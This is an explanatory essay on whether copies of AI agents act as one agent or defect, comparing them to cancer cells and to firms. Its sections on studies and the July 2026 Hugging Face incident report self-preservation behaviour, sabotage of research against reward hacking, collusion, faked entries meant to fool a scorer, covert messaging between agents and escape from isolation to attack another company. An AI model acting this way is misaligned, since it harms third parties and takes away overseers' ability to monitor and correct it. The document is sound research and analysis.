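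AI training could produce goals like these. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers models that come to want reward, the score that training uses to reinforce behaviour. Such a model might care only about its score in the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one score. Redwood Research calls actions that unconditionally work towards the same thing "terminal allies". Two instances of such a model in separate episodes are not terminal allies, even though they have the same weights, and one might take computing time that the other needs. They would be allies if developers gave them a single score for their joint work. These cases are idealised, and real models may have mixed motives.

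Alex Meinke, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that training agents to compete with each other favours goals centred on themselves. But he thinks developers currently do much more training in which an agent hands subtasks to copies of itself or continues from summaries of its own earlier work. This rewards the agent for identifying with other instances. As mild evidence, he cites a model that had learned to value reward and then tried to sabotage research on preventing reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), so that future instances could get reward more easily.

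In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether a model's idea of itself affects its willingness to give way to a copy. They trained versions of five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what "I" refers to, such as the weights or the running instance, but expressed no preferences. They then told the models about a plan to shut down their current deployment and give its work to either an identical deployment or an unrelated one.

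| What "I" refers to | Says the identical deployment is "me" | Accepts replacement by the identical deployment | Accepts replacement by the unrelated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added definition | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Models that identified with something copies can share were much more willing to give way to a copy than models that identified with the running instance. This supports Shulman's claim that views about identity could make deletion acceptable, and suggests that developers could train such views into a model. As a side effect, the training made models more likely to approve a pointless extra copy of themselves. Untrained models did so 15 per cent of the time, compared with 42 to 53 per cent for models that had learned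 to identify with their weights, family, goal or preferences.

Hao and Ho trained each version only once, and the models chose between fixed answers to hypothetical questions, so the results may not predict what agents would do with real power over their copies. Accepting replacement by a copy is also different from sharing its aims. If training had rewarded each instance separately, a model could regard an identical instance as itself and agree to shut down in its favour, yet still compete with it for the easy claims while both were running.

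## Could parts of a unified AI defect as cancer cells do?

Copies of one AI can have conflicting aims from the start, and they can also diverge as they work. Cells in a body diverge too, and some become cancerous. A cancer develops only if a cell becomes different from its neighbours, passes the difference on to its daughter cells, multiplies faster because of it and goes undetected by the body's defences. A system of many AI instances could meet some of these conditions but not others.

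### Exact copies

In cells, the differences begin with mistakes in copying DNA. The comparison is weakest here, because a computer can copy a file exactly and confirm the match with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. The simplest kind adds up the file's contents. If a model had only three weights, 314, 159 and 265, the checksum would be 738. If a copy contained 158 instead of 159, its checksum would be 737, and the computer would discard it and make another. Simple addition misses errors that cancel out, so engineers use formulas whose result changes completely when any part of the file changes. One common kind produces 256 binary digits, which gives a randomly damaged copy about a 1 in 10<sup>77</sup> chance of passing.

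A checksum only confirms that a copy matches the original. If the original has a fault, every copy with the fault will pass. A checksum of the weights also can't detect what happens to an instance once it is running, because much of that is stored outside the weights.

### How instances drift apart

An instance that has worked on one insurance claim for weeks has a long record of that work in its context (the text it can currently read), and this record may come to influence it more than its original instructions do. If it saves notes, the influence lasts into later sessions. A developer might also train some instances further to specialise in fraud or flood damage. Outsiders can change how an instance behaves too, for example by hiding instructions in a claim form. Deleting the context and notes undoes changes that came from them, but changes from further training remain in the weights.

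*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a record of past rewards can override what a model learned in training. Agents solved maths problems either by reasoning directly, which deducted 0.2 points, or by using a programming tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, had received extra training to use the tool, one from examples of good and bad answers and the other from a score. Over five rounds, the agents worked through easy problems with a record of their choices and rewards in the prompt, and then faced hard ones.

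| Model | Tool use at the start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on examples | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on a score | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The weights didn't change during the five rounds, so the drift came from the record in the prompt. Han and colleagues describe it as a shift towards self-interest, but it was not defection, because the agents did worse by their own scoring. On each hard problem, the model trained on a score gained about 0.2 points by using the tool less but lost 0.7 through lower accuracy. It had carried a habit over from easy problems to hard ones, where it lowered the score.

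In a second experiment, groups of eight agents played three rounds of a game in which each chose whether to collude. Colluders' capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore increased an agent's capital on average if the chance of success was above one half. When success required four colluders, 76.8 per cent of agents without extra training colluded, compared with 35.7 per cent of those trained with a score not to collude. But all the agents could see the previous round's result. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes drew in more agents and the effect of the training wore off. When six or eight were needed, early failures put agents off, and collusion often fell almost to zero.

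The colluders in this game took nothing from the other players, so the result is better evidence of how behaviour spreads than of agents harming their group. Training worked better in a third experiment, a bargaining game in which agents were instructed to push a number up or down. Over six rounds, agents without extra training increasingly departed from their instructions, while trained agents rarely did.

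An owner can also set instances against each other by giving them separate goals. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had three AI sellers compete over ten rounds, each aiming to maximise its own profit. With a basic prompt, the sellers pushed prices up or kept them high in one of five runs. They did so in none of five runs when the prompt advised them to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it also gave them a patient, reward-seeking persona. Five runs per prompt are too few to tell which prompt is safest.

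In another of their experiments, agents A, B and C shared one computer. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and only the first 20 hours were cheap. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials A did this for C, in some cases to gain an ally. When the favour was free, A and C tended to complete their jobs, and B could not afford to finish. If the agents had taken turns, all three would have completed the first stage in 18 hours and none could have afforded the second. So although the alliance looks like two parts robbing a third, an owner who cared only about finished jobs might have welcomed it, since it finished two instead of none. The agents had selfish goals from the start, so neither experiment shows value drift.

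### When the deviant multiplies

None of these agents could reproduce. A cell that stops doing its work does little harm to a body if it leaves no descendants. Similarly, an instance that behaves oddly does little harm to a large system if the behavior ends when the instance stops running. An instance resembles a cancer cell only if its deviation brings it resources and produces more instances that deviate in the same way.

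The owner's own routines could cause this. Suppose one of the insurer's thousand instances writes itself a note to skip the police report, and so closes 20 per cent more claims. Each week the insurer starts a thousand new instances and gives them the old ones' notes, in proportion to the claims each old instance closed. The odds that an instance has the note start at 1 to 999 and rise by 20 per cent a week, so after 38 weeks about half have it. The note spreads like a mutation in a tumour, except that the insurer copies it. The insurer could stop this by reading the notes, or by rewarding correct settlements instead of fast ones.

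Instances can also change one another directly. A tumour grows mainly because its cells divide, but collusion spread in the game because agents saw it succeed and joined in. Such behaviour spreads more like an infection than a cancer, because it can pass between different models and doesn't need the first deviant to have any copies.

### The Hugging Face incident

A forbidden plan spread among agents in this way in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation and without internet access. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent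 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and written by a Redwood Research researcher and two METR employees.

Most hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

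If we treat OpenAI's testing operation as the whole, the agents within it defected. They used computing time that OpenAI had given them for one purpose to pursue another, and took over other companies' systems. In about 7 per cent of the records METR examined, agents had also made small faked entries while testing ways to deceive the scorer, which is a little like a tumour cell hiding from the immune system. Agents, like cancer cells, can defect without malice, so calling this defection is consistent with a Hugging Face employee's view, reported by Fortune (2026), that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

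If the whole is the group of agents, the same events look like the beginning of a union. About 95 per cent of the agents ran the same internal OpenAI model. They divided up the work, and one of them sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents that were running out of time passed their findings to others. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for what they called the "collective", and METR noticed no free-riding. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. Both readings can be correct, just as cells in an advanced tumour may cooperate with each other while harming the body.

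The agents were less united than these figures suggest. Those that recruited others for risky experiments often looked for agents that had little time left or that expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. One recruiter argued that the other agent had no score to lose and that the result would help hundreds. Under Hamilton's rule, even slight concern for others can justify a sacrifice by an agent with almost nothing to lose. METR also used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and only 21 as mentioning helping their peers or strengthening the collective. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

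The agents also did not always cooperate. Some ignored requests to pause and blocked each other's work. Their willingness to help each other probably came from training, since OpenAI trains models to work in teams on some tasks and believes this led to the unauthorised messages. A body's cells help each other because they share genes, but these agents might have been just as helpful to a different model that had the same teamwork training.

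The group also grew differently from a tumour. More agents joined mainly because OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and activity dropped sharply after many runs ended early on 12 July. Knowledge could pass to later agents without any agent reproducing, because messages stayed on the board after the agents that wrote them had gone. A later set of agents found the board and adopted the first group's method for proving who had written a message.

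These findings are unusually uncertain. The investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. The investigators mostly covered 7 to 13 July, so they did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

### One fault in every copy

A tumour usually starts in one cell, and the rest of the body is healthy enough to fight it, but a fault in a model's weights is in every instance from the beginning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. All of that model's instances may therefore have shared the tendency.

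This may be why erasing the agents' first message board did not stop them. In the first week of July, before the security team understood what the agents were doing, it rebuilt the system they had been using and erased their messages as a side effect. By 8 July, agents had set up another board. Erasing the first one may have left the cause in place, as removing a tumour does in a person born with a cancer-causing mutation in every cell.

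Even a shared tendency needs a trigger. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents took part, and most of those had been stuck. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

Faults that appear everywhere at once are also harder to discover in advance. Suppose each of a thousand instances has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail every day, and a month of testing reveals about 300 failures. If instead all thousand fail on the same trigger, which occurs on 1 per cent of days, the average number of failures is the same, but the chance that a month of testing reveals none is 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or 74 per cent. The first failure observed is then likely to involve every instance.

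Using one copy to inspect another doesn't solve the problem if both have the same fault. An immune system built from a tumour's own cells would have a similar weakness. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the incident, although about 5 per cent of the agents involved had been running that model. The investigators found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

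In other ways, shared weights make treatment easier. A developer can change every instance it controls by withdrawing or retraining the model, whereas a doctor can't replace a faulty gene in every cell of an adult. An attacker who had stolen the weights could still run the old version. OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights. In later tests, it also found that adding the instructions and software it uses with its public ChatGPT models could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

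Defences such as DNA repair operate in nearly all the body's cells, but a company has to choose where to use its defences. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. People also had earlier chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

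### Cancer as a loss of larger goals

*From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026), which has not been peer-reviewed, gives less weight to mutation and selection and treats cancer as a change in the size of a cell's goals. It calls the largest goal an agent can pursue, measured in space and time, the agent's "cognitive light cone". A single cell regulates conditions such as its own acidity and food supply. Embryonic cells that exchange signals can together pursue a much larger goal, such as building a limb. When a cell loses contact with the others, it returns to the small goals of a single-celled organism and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings.

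The paper extends this to externalities, which are costs that one party imposes on another without agreement. Suppose Alice gets $10 of enjoyment from a noisy party that costs Bob $20 worth of sleep. If both are perfectly rational, Bob can pay her $15 to stop, and each is $5 better off. If the party is worth $20 to her and his sleep is worth only $10, he puts up with the noise. Lyons and colleagues argue that standard theory must then count the noise as something Bob chose, which leaves no room for externalities. They instead define an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cognitive light cone. They see AI misalignment as a failure to extend these cones across humans and AIs, and suggest that markets could help extend them.

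The comparison works only if loss of contact is a main cause of cancer and AI agents do harm mainly because their goals are too small. The maths agents fit the second condition fairly well, because they avoided a small immediate loss and missed a larger reward. The Hugging Face agents fit it badly, because many of them became more dangerous by moving from their own tasks to the larger aims of the group. Lyons and colleagues could reply that even these larger aims left out Hugging Face's interests. But then the problem was what the goals included, and making them larger would not necessarily have fixed it, since an AI could have plans for the whole planet that take no account of the people on it.

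### AI as the tumour

Some writers on internet forums liken AI to a tumour in human society. One describes an ancient community of microbes in which some cells escape the limits on their growth and seem certain to take over. Yet today's large organisms consist mostly of cells that cooperate, and some of these organisms eventually reached the Moon. The writer concludes that people should get better at working together instead of building a superintelligence that they would fail to control.

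The history of cells supports this conclusion only if selection acts on societies as it did on bodies. Many bodies with poor defences against cancer died, and the descendants of better-defended ones took their place. Human civilisation has no population of rivals to replace it if its defences fail. A tumour also usually dies with its host, which limits how far it can spread, whereas an AI that could run its own power stations and factories might survive without us. Better institutions may still be a good idea, but the success of multicellular life is weak evidence that they would be enough.

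Another version of the argument is that in a swarm of robots that build more robots, one will eventually turn against the swarm's goals, escape detection and multiply. The faulty robot would have to pass its fault on to the robots it builds, and get enough materials and energy to build them. Any fixed chance of this each year, however small, makes it nearly certain over a long enough time. But designers could keep lowering the chance, for instance by having a separate system check each new robot's software before it can start. Elephants have vastly more cells than mice but not vastly more cancer, so defences can sometimes keep up as the number of parts grows.

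These comparisons with disease all assume a healthy state to return to. When a surgeon removes a tumour, the remaining cells usually keep the patient alive, because natural selection shaped them to do so. But an AI system might not be good for people even after its defecting parts are removed. Forum critics of the analogy give the example of a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Its parts could all cooperate perfectly, and better protection against defectors would make it more dangerous. Defection from a group with harmful aims can even help outsiders. During the July incident, a few agents defected from the group by refusing to take part in the attack, and according to OpenAI some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

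## Why do firms exist, and what limits their size?

Unlike bodies, firms are unions that people design. Economists have tried to explain why firms do some things themselves and buy others.

A miller supplies a baker with flour because the price is right, not because anyone orders him to. But Coase (1937) observed in *The Nature of the Firm* that a worker inside a firm changes departments because a manager tells him to. If prices coordinate people so well, why does anyone give orders? And if orders work better, why isn't the whole economy one firm?

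### The cost of using the market

Coase argued that firms exist because dealing through a market has costs, which economists now call transaction costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. A long contract saves on repeated bargaining, but the buyer can't say years ahead exactly what she will need. Employment avoids this problem because a worker agrees, in return for a wage, to follow instructions within certain limits, and the employer can fill in the details later.

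Organising work inside a firm also costs money. Coase suggested that as a firm grows, each additional activity may be harder to organise, and managers may make more mistakes about where to use people and machines. Large firms may also have to pay more for staff who would rather work in small ones. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

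Suppose a furniture maker needs five deliveries, each worth 100 to it. Vans and drivers cost the same whoever supplies them, so we can ignore that cost. Arranging a delivery through the market costs 8. Organising the first delivery within the firm costs 5, and each further one costs 1 more than the last.

| Delivery | Cost of organising it inside | Cost of using the market | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
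| First | 5 | 8 | Inside |
| Second | 6 | 8 | Inside |
| Third | 7 | 8 | Inside |
| Fourth | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Fifth | 9 | 8 | Market |

The firm keeps 95 from the first delivery if it organises the job itself and 92 if it buys the delivery from outside. By the fifth delivery, buying is cheaper. Organising all five itself would cost the firm 35 and buying all five would cost 40, while the cheapest mix of the two costs 34.

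New technology can make firms larger or smaller. Coase pointed out that the telephone made it cheaper both to run a firm and to deal with outsiders, so its effect on the size of firms depended on which cost fell more. If the telephone cut the market cost in this example from 8 to 5 and each inside cost by 1, the firm would organise the first delivery itself, break even on the second and buy the rest. If it instead cut the market cost by 1 and each inside cost by 3, the firm would organise all five itself.

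In Coase's theory, a firm stops growing when organizing one more transaction internally would cost as much as using the market, but the theory doesn't explain much about what makes either cost high. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) recalls that transaction costs got a bad name because economists could use them to explain any arrangement after the fact. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, were also unconvinced that an owner's limited capacity to manage restricts a firm's size, since an overstretched owner can hire another manager.

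### Hold-up

Williamson argued that markets work badly when a deal requires an investment that is worth much less in any other use. Before the investment, a buyer may have many suppliers to choose from. Afterwards, the two sides depend on each other, and either can demand better terms by threatening to withdraw, a problem economists call hold-up.

*Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle* (Crémer, 2010) illustrates the problem with a 1978 example from Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian. If an oil well is on the coast, a tanker can take the oil to any of several refineries, and can carry oil from other wells if the deal collapses. If the well is in a desert, it needs a pipeline to one particular refinery, and the pipeline has no other use.

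Suppose an independent company spends 60 on a pipeline from an oil well to a refinery because the refinery has promised to pay it 75. The pipeline would fetch 10 as scrap. Once it is built, the refinery finds a reason to reopen the deal and offers 15. The company would lose 45 by accepting and 50 by scrapping the pipeline, so it accepts. If it had foreseen this, it would not have built the pipeline, and both sides would have missed a profitable deal. The pipeline company could likewise demand better terms from the refinery if the refinery had no other source of oil. A firm that owns the well, the pipeline and the refinery gains nothing by having one of them demand better terms from another.

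Williamson argues that contracts can't fully prevent hold-up, because people can't foresee everything and so all complex contracts have gaps. Most gaps do little harm, because people usually keep to the spirit of an agreement. They become dangerous when the two sides depend on each other and a large disturbance, such as a collapse in the oil price, makes it profitable to stop cooperating. Williamson's theory therefore predicts that firms will buy standard goods from others but keep activities that need specialised investment in-house. He reports that economists had run more than 800 tests of transaction cost economics by 2006, and cites a review that found them broadly supportive.

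### Who decides what the contract leaves open?

Hold-up explains why firms might want to merge, but Grossman and Hart asked what a merger changes. A supplier who was self-interested as an independent owner will be just as self-interested as an employee, but they argued that the merger changes who decides whatever the contract leaves open. They called the rights to make those decisions "residual rights of control" and defined owning an asset as having these rights over it.

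For example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book. The book sells unexpectedly well, and the contract doesn't cover a second print run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to do one. If a second run is profitable, the two will probably agree to it no matter which of them owns the press, but the owner gets a larger share of the profit because they can refuse.

The prospect of that bargain affects what both sides do beforehand. Suppose the printer could make an effort that would cost her 15 and add 40 to the profit from a second run. The contract can't reward her for the effort because no court could verify it. If she owns the press and expects half of the extra profit, she expects 20 and makes the effort. If the publisher owns the press and could find someone else to run it, she might expect only 10, so she doesn't make the effort and the two of them together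 miss out on a net gain of 25.

The publisher may also have to invest, for instance by promoting the author, and he has more reason to do so if he owns the press. Buying a supplier strengthens one side's incentive to invest but weakens the other's. Grossman and Hart conclude that common ownership works best when one side's investment matters much more than the other's, and separate ownership works best when both matter. Oliver Hart and John Moore extended the theory to more people and more assets.

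### A test in the insurance industry

Grossman and Hart compared their theory with figures from American insurance, where the important asset is the list of clients. Some insurance agents own their lists, so they can move a client to another insurer. Others sell for a company that owns the list.

An insurance agent who deals with claims quickly makes clients more likely to renew for years, so the company has to reward her through commissions on later renewals. If the company owns the client list, it may raise prices or cut service, and she loses those commissions when clients leave. If she owns the list, she can take the clients to another insurer. But the company then has less reason to pay for advertising and training, because she could also take clients it had attracted.

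The theory predicts that agents will own the list where renewals depend most on their work. They should own it less often in life insurance than in car or home insurance, because life insurance customers are less inclined to switch. Someone who falls ill may be unable to buy another life policy, so they have a strong reason to keep the one they have, however good the agent is.

Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 per cent of premiums in property and casualty insurance, which includes cars and homes, but only about 12 per cent in life insurance. Within life insurance, there was a similar difference between term policies, which come up for renewal every few years, and whole-life policies, which don't. In one survey, 46 per cent of agents said they often placed term policies with companies that let the agent own the list, compared with 19 per cent for whole-life policies.

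These figures fit the prediction, but they don't isolate the cause, because kinds of insurance differ in many ways besides how clients renew. The economist Howard Marvel had already proposed a different explanation. An insurer that attracts customers by advertising may require its agents to sell only its policies, so that they can't pass those customers to a rival that advertises less and pays higher commissions. Grossman and Hart object that this doesn't explain why companies use tied agents so much more often for life insurance. Antràs, in *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, reviews later research on international trade, which he too describes only as suggestive of the theory's relevance.

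### The cost of watching people

Even when one firm owns every asset, its staff have aims of their own. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that firms arise where people work in teams and it is hard to tell who contributed what. Suppose ten removal workers share takings of 1,000 a day equally. If one slacks and the takings fall by 50, he loses only 5. If all ten slack, the takings fall by 500 and each loses 50. A supervisor could solve this by hiring the workers, paying them wages and keeping whatever is left, which gives her good reason to watch them carefully.

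Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, thought that teamwork explained only a small part of the problem, which arises whenever one person (the agent, in the economists' sense) makes decisions on behalf of another (the principal). They divided agency costs into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, and what the principal still loses when the agent's decisions don't suit them.

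Their main case is the manager of a company with outside shareholders. Suppose the manager is at first the sole owner. A grander office would cost the company $100,000 and is worth $30,000 to her, so she doesn't order it. If she sells 80 per cent of the shares but stays on as manager, her share of the cost falls to $20,000, and she orders the office. The shareholders might spend $20,000 on auditors to prevent this kind of spending, and she might spend $5,000 on reports to reassure them. If waste still costs them $15,000, the agency cost is the total of the three amounts, $40,000.

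Jensen and Meckling say that agency costs arise at every level of management. If managers at each level carry out 95 per cent of what the level above wants, five levels deliver only 77 per cent (0.95<sup>5</sup>). But a firm also has agency costs when it deals with outside contractors. Agency costs therefore limit a firm's size only if they are higher for an extra employee than for a contractor who does the same job.

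Jensen and Meckling also warn against treating a firm as a person with intentions. They compare its behaviour to a market's, where people with conflicting aims reach some balance through contracts. A firm therefore puts people under common control without necessarily giving them shared goals.

### Knowledge that head office lacks

Even if its staff were perfectly loyal, a head office would not know everything they know. The economist Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nearly everyone has some useful knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A garage manager might know that her best mechanic is ill, that a part will arrive at ten and that one customer can wait until tomorrow. When these facts reach a distant office as statistics, much of the detail is lost and the rest may be out of date. Hayek concluded that people can make good use of such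 knowledge only if they are free to act on it.

They also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that they can learn enough from prices. If someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises and other users economise without needing to know why tin has become scarcer.

Large firms have a problem similar to the one Hayek identified in centrally planned economies. Williamson uses Hayek's argument to explain what markets do well, and adds a point from the business executive and management writer Chester Barnard that some changes require people to act together. Thousands of tin users can each respond to a price on their own, but if a refinery switches to a different grade of oil, the well and the pipeline may have to change on the same day. Williamson expects markets to be better at handling changes people can make independently, and firms to be better at handling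 changes that must be coordinated.

### The puzzle of selective intervention

Real firms stop far short of running the whole economy, so some step in the following argument must be wrong. A large firm could apparently have both advantages by buying its supplier, telling the supplier's managers to carry on exactly as before, and stepping in only when coordination would help. The merged firm would never do worse than the two separate ones, and would sometimes do better. It could then keep buying suppliers on the same terms until it ran the whole economy.

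Williamson located the mistake in four promises that the plan depends on.

| Promise | Why the other side can't rely on it |
|---|---|
| The owner will let the new division keep its profits | The owner controls the accounts and can move profits elsewhere |
| The division's managers will take good care of equipment they no longer own | Neglect shows up late and is hard to prove |
| The owner will intervene only when it produces a net gain | The owner can misrepresent the circumstances |
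| The owner will report any gains honestly and share them as agreed | The owner does the calculation |

Suppose a division manager could raise her division's profit from 100 to 140 through effort that costs her 20. The owner has promised that she can keep the profit, but could afterward charge her division an extra 30 for head-office expenses. She would then keep only 10 of the added profit, less than the 20 her effort cost her. If she expects this, she won't make the effort, and the firm loses an improvement that an independent supplier would have made.

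The two sides can't just put the promises in a contract. As Grossman and Hart point out, an owner's residual rights are the powers nobody could specify in advance, so nobody can write an enforceable clause that says when the owner may use them. Courts are also less help inside a firm because, as Williamson notes, they enforce contracts between companies but generally leave a company to settle disputes between its own divisions.

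Even a well-meaning owner can weaken a manager's incentive to work. Crémer describes an owner who can observe a manager directly and so knows that she is able even when her results are bad. An outside customer would judge her by results alone. She may therefore work less hard for the owner, because she no longer needs good results to prove her ability. To prevent this, the owner would have to promise to ignore what he knows about her, but once he knew she was able, he would be foolish to keep that promise.

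Lobbying causes a similar difficulty. Division heads spend time trying to influence head office. Head office could discourage this by refusing to listen, but Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued that once useful information has arrived, it will want to act on it. Crémer finds that in all the main solutions to the puzzle, the owner can still act after making the agreement and can't credibly promise not to.

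The problem can also arise within a single company when its leaders try to delegate. *More on Selective Intervention* describes the case of Oticon, a Danish hearing-aid maker that experimented with a very flat, decentralised organisation. Managers intervened selectively, which made the experiment hard to sustain.

Economists still disagree about how much this explains. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, questions whether "impossible" is the right word. An owner who expects to work with the same managers for years has some reason to keep promises that no court would enforce, because he would lose their trust by breaking one. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, prefers Ludwig von Mises's argument about economic calculation, and notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow instead emphasized how information is structured inside firms. These explanations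 are compatible, since a head office could be both poorly informed and unable to commit to its promises.

Crémer also asks the reverse question of why two firms that would gain from merging don't stay separate and sign a contract to act as if they had merged. Such a contract fails for the same reason, because each firm would still control its own assets and could depart from the plan wherever the contract had a gap. If both sides could make fully binding promises about every situation, either arrangement could imitate the other, and hold-up and selective intervention would give them no reason to prefer one.

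## Would AI agents integrate or trade?

Much of the cost of running a firm or dealing with another one arises because the people involved want different things. AI agents might be able to change what they want, and Dai based his 2008 message on this difference. Two companies can cooperate by trading, but they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side hides information. Merging avoids some of these costs but creates agency costs that last as long as the merged firm does. Two AIs could instead build a successor to pursue an agreed combination of their goals, check it once during construction, and give it all their information and assets.

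Suppose two companies would pay 8 a year in trading costs if they stayed separate, or 5 a year in agency costs if they merged. Over 20 years, they would pay 160 by trading or 100 by merging. If two AIs pay 60 once to build and check a successor, they will have spent less than the trading pair within eight years, and less than the merged firm after 12.

Dai thought a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton for this reason. The argument depends on the check being easy and reliable. He expected it to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

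Other minds might be unable to merge but able to rewrite their own goals. They could all adopt one combined goal, with a trusted third party to confirm that each had really changed. Dai noticed that this might stop working once only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

### A company of copies

A later post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019), makes a related argument that doesn't require AIs to combine their goals. A company could staff itself with copies of one AGI that are all loyal to its chief executive. In many industries larger firms have an advantage, for example because they can spread fixed costs over more sales. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies tend to stop growing at a certain size. Dai blames most of this cost on differences in what people want. Copies with the same aims would have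 no reason to hide bad news from each other and wouldn't need auditing, so the company could grow much larger. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything.

Mergers between monopolies in different industries are one source of gain. Suppose one company makes all the motors for fans, at a cost of $20 each, and another makes all the fans, with motors as its only cost. At a price of $80 the fan maker sells 20 fans, and every dollar off the price sells one more. The motor maker earns most by charging $60 per motor, and the fan maker then earns most by charging $80 per fan. Their profits are $800 and $400. If they merge, the combined company gets motors at cost, and its best price for a fan is $60. It sells 40 fans and makes $1,600, and buyers pay less. Human-run monopolies can also gain this way, but Dai expects AI to remove most of the internal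 costs that stop them from growing.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling, provided that people can make AGI loyal, but he raised several objections in the comments. He argued that copies with the same aims still know different things, and that sharing what they know takes effort. At the large companies where he had worked, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too big and complex to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company.

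Dai replied with a model from Hanson in which each division runs like a separate company and the chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. This arrangement, called selective intervention, fails in human firms because neither side can rely on the other's promises. Copies that all want the same outcome wouldn't need such promises, so they would avoid one of the constraints on human firms. However, identical weights don't guarantee that copies share the same aims.

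Shah also worried that the divisions of one company would no longer compete with outside firms. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts, and the company could close any that lost more than it contributed to the rest of the company. Shah had imagined each division as the only supplier in its field, so closing one would leave no alternative. Shah ended up more convinced that conflicting aims hurt firms more than other coordination problems do. Dai still had some doubt because of Hanson's objection that shared values don't ensure good coordination.

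The two also disagreed about the law. Shah pointed out that monopolies often want to merge today and that governments stop them. Dai thought competition between countries would put pressure on governments to relax such rules, since a country that placed its whole economy under one AGI might outgrow the rest. But he admitted that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, which he called a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

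### Firms that can copy themselves

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that the best-run company doesn't take over every industry because companies vary and face selection but can't reproduce. A company can set up a new division or spin one off, but the result may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful, because nobody can copy qualities that depend on particular people and how they work together.

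If AIs did all the work, a company could copy its staff. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Each copy would specialise, and a central AI would absorb what they all learned. Google could also copy a whole team that had worked well and give each copy a different project. Patel says he is only 25 per cent sure that such firms would work roughly this way.

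Patel draws on Coase to argue that these firms would probably be much larger than today's, but he doesn't think one of them would inevitably absorb the economy. His reason comes from a comparison of two kinds of feedback in Branwen's essay. A company that makes a million decisions a year can't tell which were good just from whether it has gone bankrupt, so it also relies on faster internal measures, such as sales forecasts and department targets. These can be wrong, and a company that trusts them completely may get very good at the wrong thing. Profit and loss are slower feedback, but they depend on what customers actually buy. Patel concludes that a firm that grows too large risks basing its plans on internal models that don't match the real market.

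This is a problem for Dai's reply about separate accounts. In a company that ran the whole economy, a steel division could look profitable only because head office had set a high price for steel. The company's final customers would still choose what to buy, so some outside test would remain, but there would be no rival steelmaker to compare the division with to see whether it was wasting money. Copies with perfectly shared aims could still all make the same mistake.

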